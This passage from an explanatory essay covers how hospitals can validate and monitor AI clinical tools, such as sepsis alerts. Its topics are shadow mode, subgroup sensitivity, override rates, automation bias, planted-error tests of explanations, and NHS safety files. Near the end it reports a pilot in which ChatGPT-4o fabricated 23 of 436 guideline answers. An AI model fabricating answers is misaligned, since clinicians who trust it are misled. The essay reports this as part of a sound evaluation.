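The hospital should next run the tool on its own patients for some months without showing anyone the alerts, then compare the scores with what happened to those patients. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) calls this "shadow mode" and recommends repeating the audit once staff can see the results.

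An average can hide poor performance in one group. Suppose the tool flags 205 of 330 patients with sepsis, or 62%. These could be 165 of 250 medical patients (66%) and 40 of 80 surgical patients (50%). The 16-point gap has an interval of about 4 to 28 points, so it is probably real, and the tool would fall below the 55% mark on the surgical wards. Nurses there should be less reassured when there is no alert, but they could not have learned this from an explanation of an alert. Delegates at a February 2026 workshop raised the same problem with a skin cancer tool that may do worse on darker skin, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*.

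The College also suggests counting the cases that the AI found and staff had missed. For sepsis, the nearest equivalent is the number of patients the tool flagged before anyone had acted. If staff had already started treating 150 of the 205 flagged patients, the tool could have led to earlier care for only 55, or 17% of all patients with sepsis.

For some patient groups, a hospital needs to decide whether a tool covers them before it counts anything. The College describes an invented case in which a triage tool for head scans was not approved for children. A radiographer saw a bleed on a child's scan but assumed the tool would mark it as urgent, and the report came hours late. A hospital should get written confirmation of which patients a tool covers and make sure staff know.

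### Step five: monitoring after purchase

Once the tool is live, the easiest thing to count is overrides, meaning alerts that nurses dismiss. On its own, the override rate proves nothing. A low rate may mean that the tool is usually right or that nurses accept whatever it produces. A high rate may mean a poor tool, careful nurses or tired ones. Here are two imaginary hospitals that each receive alerts for 1,405 patients and dismiss 60% of them:

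| | Careful hospital | Careless hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts dismissed | 843 | 843 |
| Wrong alerts dismissed (of 1,200) | 833 | 720 |
| Patients with sepsis dismissed (of 205) | 10 | 123 |

Nurses in the careless hospital might as well be rolling dice, but its override rate is identical.

Agreement between staff and AI is just as hard to interpret. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a trial of FAMOS, a monitoring dashboard from the company Newton's Tree, in which four people in Glasgow and four in Leeds read chest X-rays. Agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, some of them working at night, while three of the four in Leeds were radiographers with over ten years' experience who read during office hours. The MHRA suggests that the Glasgow readers may have succumbed to automation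 bias.

Trainees may have been relying too heavily on the tool, but they could also have been learning from a tool that was usually right, and the MHRA accepts that a single reader might account for the trend. The interim results do not separate agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with incorrect ones. Elsewhere in its report, the MHRA refers to "a pattern of over-reliance" at one site, but these figures cannot establish that.

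Reversals, in which a later clinician undoes the first decision, are more informative. For example, a nurse might dismiss an alert and a doctor start sepsis treatment that evening. The careless hospital would soon have many reversals. They are still an imperfect measure, because the later clinician can be wrong too.

Review time is a weaker signal. Delegates at the February workshop thought that shorter reviews and less user feedback might indicate fading attention, but warned that other things affect both. For example, a nurse may review faster after learning where to look. Staff may also stop checking an accurate tool and accept everything, or stop reading a sepsis alert that is wrong about most of the patients it flags and dismiss everything. A fall in review time should therefore prompt another planted-error test, which can show what has changed. The College already recommends offline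 practice in overriding wrong outputs, so a hospital could get much of the test at little extra cost by recording the results of that training.

Any trigger for action needs enough cases to distinguish a real change from chance. For example, the Royal College of Radiologists suggests a closer review if disagreement between staff and AI on collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. With 100 cases in each audit, that is a rise from three to eight, which could easily be chance. With 200 in each, the same percentage rise would be hard to dismiss as chance. The MHRA says more generally that a threshold should be clinically meaningful as well as statistically detectable.

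The hospital should repeat its tests after updates to the AI or to the systems it works with. At one breast screening site, a routine software upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of women whom the AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%, although the AI itself had not changed. Staff recalibrated the AI's threshold, and the rate returned to normal. Small changes can also add up, so the hospital should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally tested.

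This problem is worse with language models, because a supplier can replace the underlying model without changing how the screen looks. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* discusses whether a summarisation tool could move from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.6 under a plan agreed in advance with the regulator. Delegates at the February workshop thought such a switch would usually fall outside the plan. A hospital could reasonably rerun the automated faithfulness test after every update, and the planted-error test whenever the screen layout or the model that writes the reasons changes.

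### A proposal for NHS safety files

NHS organisations can already record such results in their hazard log and clinical safety case. The standard DCB0129 requires both documents from suppliers, and DCB0160 requires them from organisations that use the suppliers' software. The log lists what could go wrong, the controls and the evidence for them, and the safety case gives the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Both standards predate the recent growth of AI, and neither specifies what evidence an explanation should provide.

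In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes to fill that gap without creating new documents. The proposal adds explanations at five points: finding hazards, checking the model, evaluating it with clinicians, justifying its release and monitoring it afterwards. Suppliers would tie each explanation to a model version and report how stable the explanations are. Safety officers, many of whom now lack a dated record of this kind, would then have one to compare with later versions.

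The proposal is less convincing on what counts as passing. In its simulated sepsis example, SHAP values show that a model gives a lot of weight to age and white cell count and little to lactate and breathing rate. Because the model might miss unusual cases, the developers log this as a hazard and retrain the model. New SHAP values then look more balanced, and LIME explanations of single predictions fit what doctors would expect. But the example gives no figure for missed patients before or after retraining, so we can't tell whether the model became safer. SHAP was useful for identifying a possible hazard, but the developers should have used local validation to decide whether the retraining worked.

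Gigiu rightly treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", but also calls them core safety evidence in the same discussion. The evaluation with clinicians covers usability and whether the model's reasoning fits their judgement. It doesn't count the errors they catch, though this would be easy to add. The log could list the hazard "a nurse acts on a wrong alert because its reasons are convincing", and the hospital could treat the explanation as a control only if the planted-error test showed a benefit.

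As of November 2025, nobody had tried the framework in a live NHS setting. Gigiu suggested a pilot in the MHRA's AI Airlock programme. The Airlock's second phase, which ended in March 2026, focused on other subjects, including intended purpose and updates. A third phase has three years of funding from April 2026, so the framework could still be piloted there.

### Hospitals and regulators that have run parts of the procedure

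Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, which began using the insulin tool in December 2022, has come closest to running the comparison in step three. In the study by He and colleagues, everyone saw the AI's dose alone before seeing it with explanations, so practice could have contributed to the small improvement in accuracy. The researchers put errors into some explanations but not the doses, so the study doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice.

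In the MHRA's pilot, OncoFlow's developers measured how accurately their cancer treatment tool extracted facts from reports and matched patients to guidelines. They also surveyed 16 clinicians about explanations. 94% valued seeing how the model weighted clinical features, and only one would have accepted a recommendation without reasons. A designer can use these opinions, but a safety officer can't tell from them how many wrong treatments the clinicians would have caught.

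The pilot's test of SmartGuideline, a tool that answers doctors' questions from national guidelines, is a better model for planning. Its maker, AutoMedica, expected SmartGuideline to fabricate no answers and ChatGPT-4o to fabricate about 5%. It calculated that it needed 203 answers from each for a 90% chance of detecting that difference, and then evaluated 436. SmartGuideline fabricated none and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 23. Zero fabrications in 436 answers is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. A hospital running a planted-error test would count the errors that people catch, not the errors that a tool makes, but it could also calculate its sample size first.

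### Cost and small hospitals

The obvious objection to such a test is the staff time it takes, which might total a few weeks of one person's work. Suppose 24 nurses each read 20 wrong alerts and 10 right ones, at two minutes per alert. That takes 24 hours and gives 240 readings of wrong alerts and 120 of right ones per arm. If the test uses 120 past alerts, and two doctors each spend 15 minutes on every alert to establish whether it was right, that takes another 60 hours. Analysis and administration make up the rest. A large hospital can spare this time for a tool that flags 1,400 patients a year, but probably not for every piece of software it buys.

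A small hospital sees too few patients to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely, whatever its budget. With 1,000 admissions a year, it would see about 33 patients with sepsis. If the tool flagged 20 of them, its true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 75%. The Royal College of Radiologists says that a targeted manual review can give "equivalent assurance on a smaller scale" where a hospital lacks the right computer systems. That seems too generous, because the simple audit it describes looks only at cases the AI flagged, so it would reveal false alarms but not the patients the tool missed.

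Shared testing is a more promising answer. One laboratory can run the faithfulness test for every hospital that uses the same version with the same settings. Hospitals with similar staff and the same screen could pool their nurses for a planted-error test, although the contrast between Leeds and Glasgow suggests reporting results for experienced staff and trainees separately. Local validation is the hardest step to share, because the Epic model's results differed so much between health systems. Small hospitals in one region could still combine their counts if their patients and laboratories are similar. Radiology departments can use the College's registry of AI tools to find others with the same product.

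The Health Sector Coordinating Council sets lighter baseline requirements for small and rural hospitals and recommends that hospitals validate tools jointly with suppliers. Joint validation would spread the cost, but the hospitals or an independent centre should choose the test cases, because a supplier could easily pick errors that its explanations happen to expose.

A hospital that can't arrange any of this can still buy the tool if there is good evidence of its accuracy. But it should not list the explanations as a safety control, and it should plan its staffing and protocols as if the nurse could see only the score.
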